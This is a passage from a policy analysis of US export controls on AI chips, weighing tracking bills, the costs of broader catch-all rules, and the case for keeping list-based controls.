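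Two other bills would address gaps that tracking leaves open. The AI Overwatch Act, also attached to the defence bill, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress a larger role in decisions to loosen controls, and restrict remote access. The administration had commented on the bills but not endorsed them by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a whistleblower bill, passed the Senate in May and went to the House. It would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. None of these bills was law in early December.

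### What broader controls cost

Over-compliance is the drawback that honest buyers notice first. A supplier that fears a penalty may drop a customer the government has not listed. The Legal 500 article warns companies that depend on one source of advanced chips to prepare for this, because such a cut-off comes without official notice and cannot be appealed. TSMC's pause on phone and car chips in November was a mild example. Companies seldom announce the lawful orders they refuse, so the total is hard to measure.

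Lost sales are easier to count. AMD wrote off about $800 million after the April 2025 restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Eastland reports that Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, a rough indication of the sales that lower thresholds would put at risk. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China.

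Foreign substitutes are a larger worry in the long run, because a customer that redesigns its products around another supplier may not return. Tracking could push even friendly customers to other suppliers. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, which presents the view of the American technology trade group ITI, reports that some countries want to replace American software with open-source alternatives and that others have barred their governments from using certain American software. ITI fears that requiring reports on the work customers run on American chips would increase their distrust.

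BIS would also have to handle the alerts and licence applications that a broader system produced. Suppose 1 million chips abroad each have their location checked once a month, and 1% miss the check because of repairs or network faults. BIS would receive 10,000 alerts a month, or about 67 for each of its 150 agents. It could wait until a chip had missed several checks in a row, which would remove most false alarms but give smugglers a few months' head start. Chips are also installed together in servers and racks, so one fault would often explain dozens of alerts. Wider catch-all rules take more work, because an official has to judge the buyer in each licence application.

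Allies would have to agree to much of this. American inspectors cannot enter a Malaysian data centre without permission, and the Dutch government already objects to American rules on ASML's machines. Remote disablement would be even harder to accept. Ansari considers the main objection political, since few countries want a foreign government to be able to switch off their computers.

Those who favour strict control doubt that substitutes are as close as the industry claims. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* adds that Chinese chips have unstable and poorly documented software. Smuggled chips can also sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay if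 Huawei's products were as good. The premium means that even a control that smugglers partly evade raises China's costs.

This reply is convincing for AI chips over the next few years. It is weaker for vacuum valves, which Japanese and German companies already make. It also doesn't address the concern about allies, whose customers have legal access to American chips but could come to prefer something else.

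### The case for keeping lists

Lists give sellers certainty. An engineer can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet before the company takes an order, and any other honest engineer will get the same answer, whereas honest compliance officers may disagree about whether a new cloud company in Warsaw looks suspicious. Certainty also makes punishment fairer, because a company that ships an H100 to Shanghai without a licence cannot claim to have misjudged the customer.

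Lists require little work from honest traders. A firm with 200 products and 5,000 customers has to classify the 200 products, and reclassify them only when a product or the list changes. Under a broad catch-all rule, it may have to assess all 5,000 customers, and reassess them when their owners change.

Governments also find lists easier to agree on than catch-alls, because they can share a list and still disagree about whom to refuse.

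Chip tracking also depends on lists, because a registry has to define which chips belong in it. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, used entries 3A090 and 4A090, which would have left out the H20. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* goes further and proposes making security features a condition of exporting listed chips, with more time to comply for features that still need research. That would improve enforcement for listed chips, but BIS would still have to decide which chips to list.
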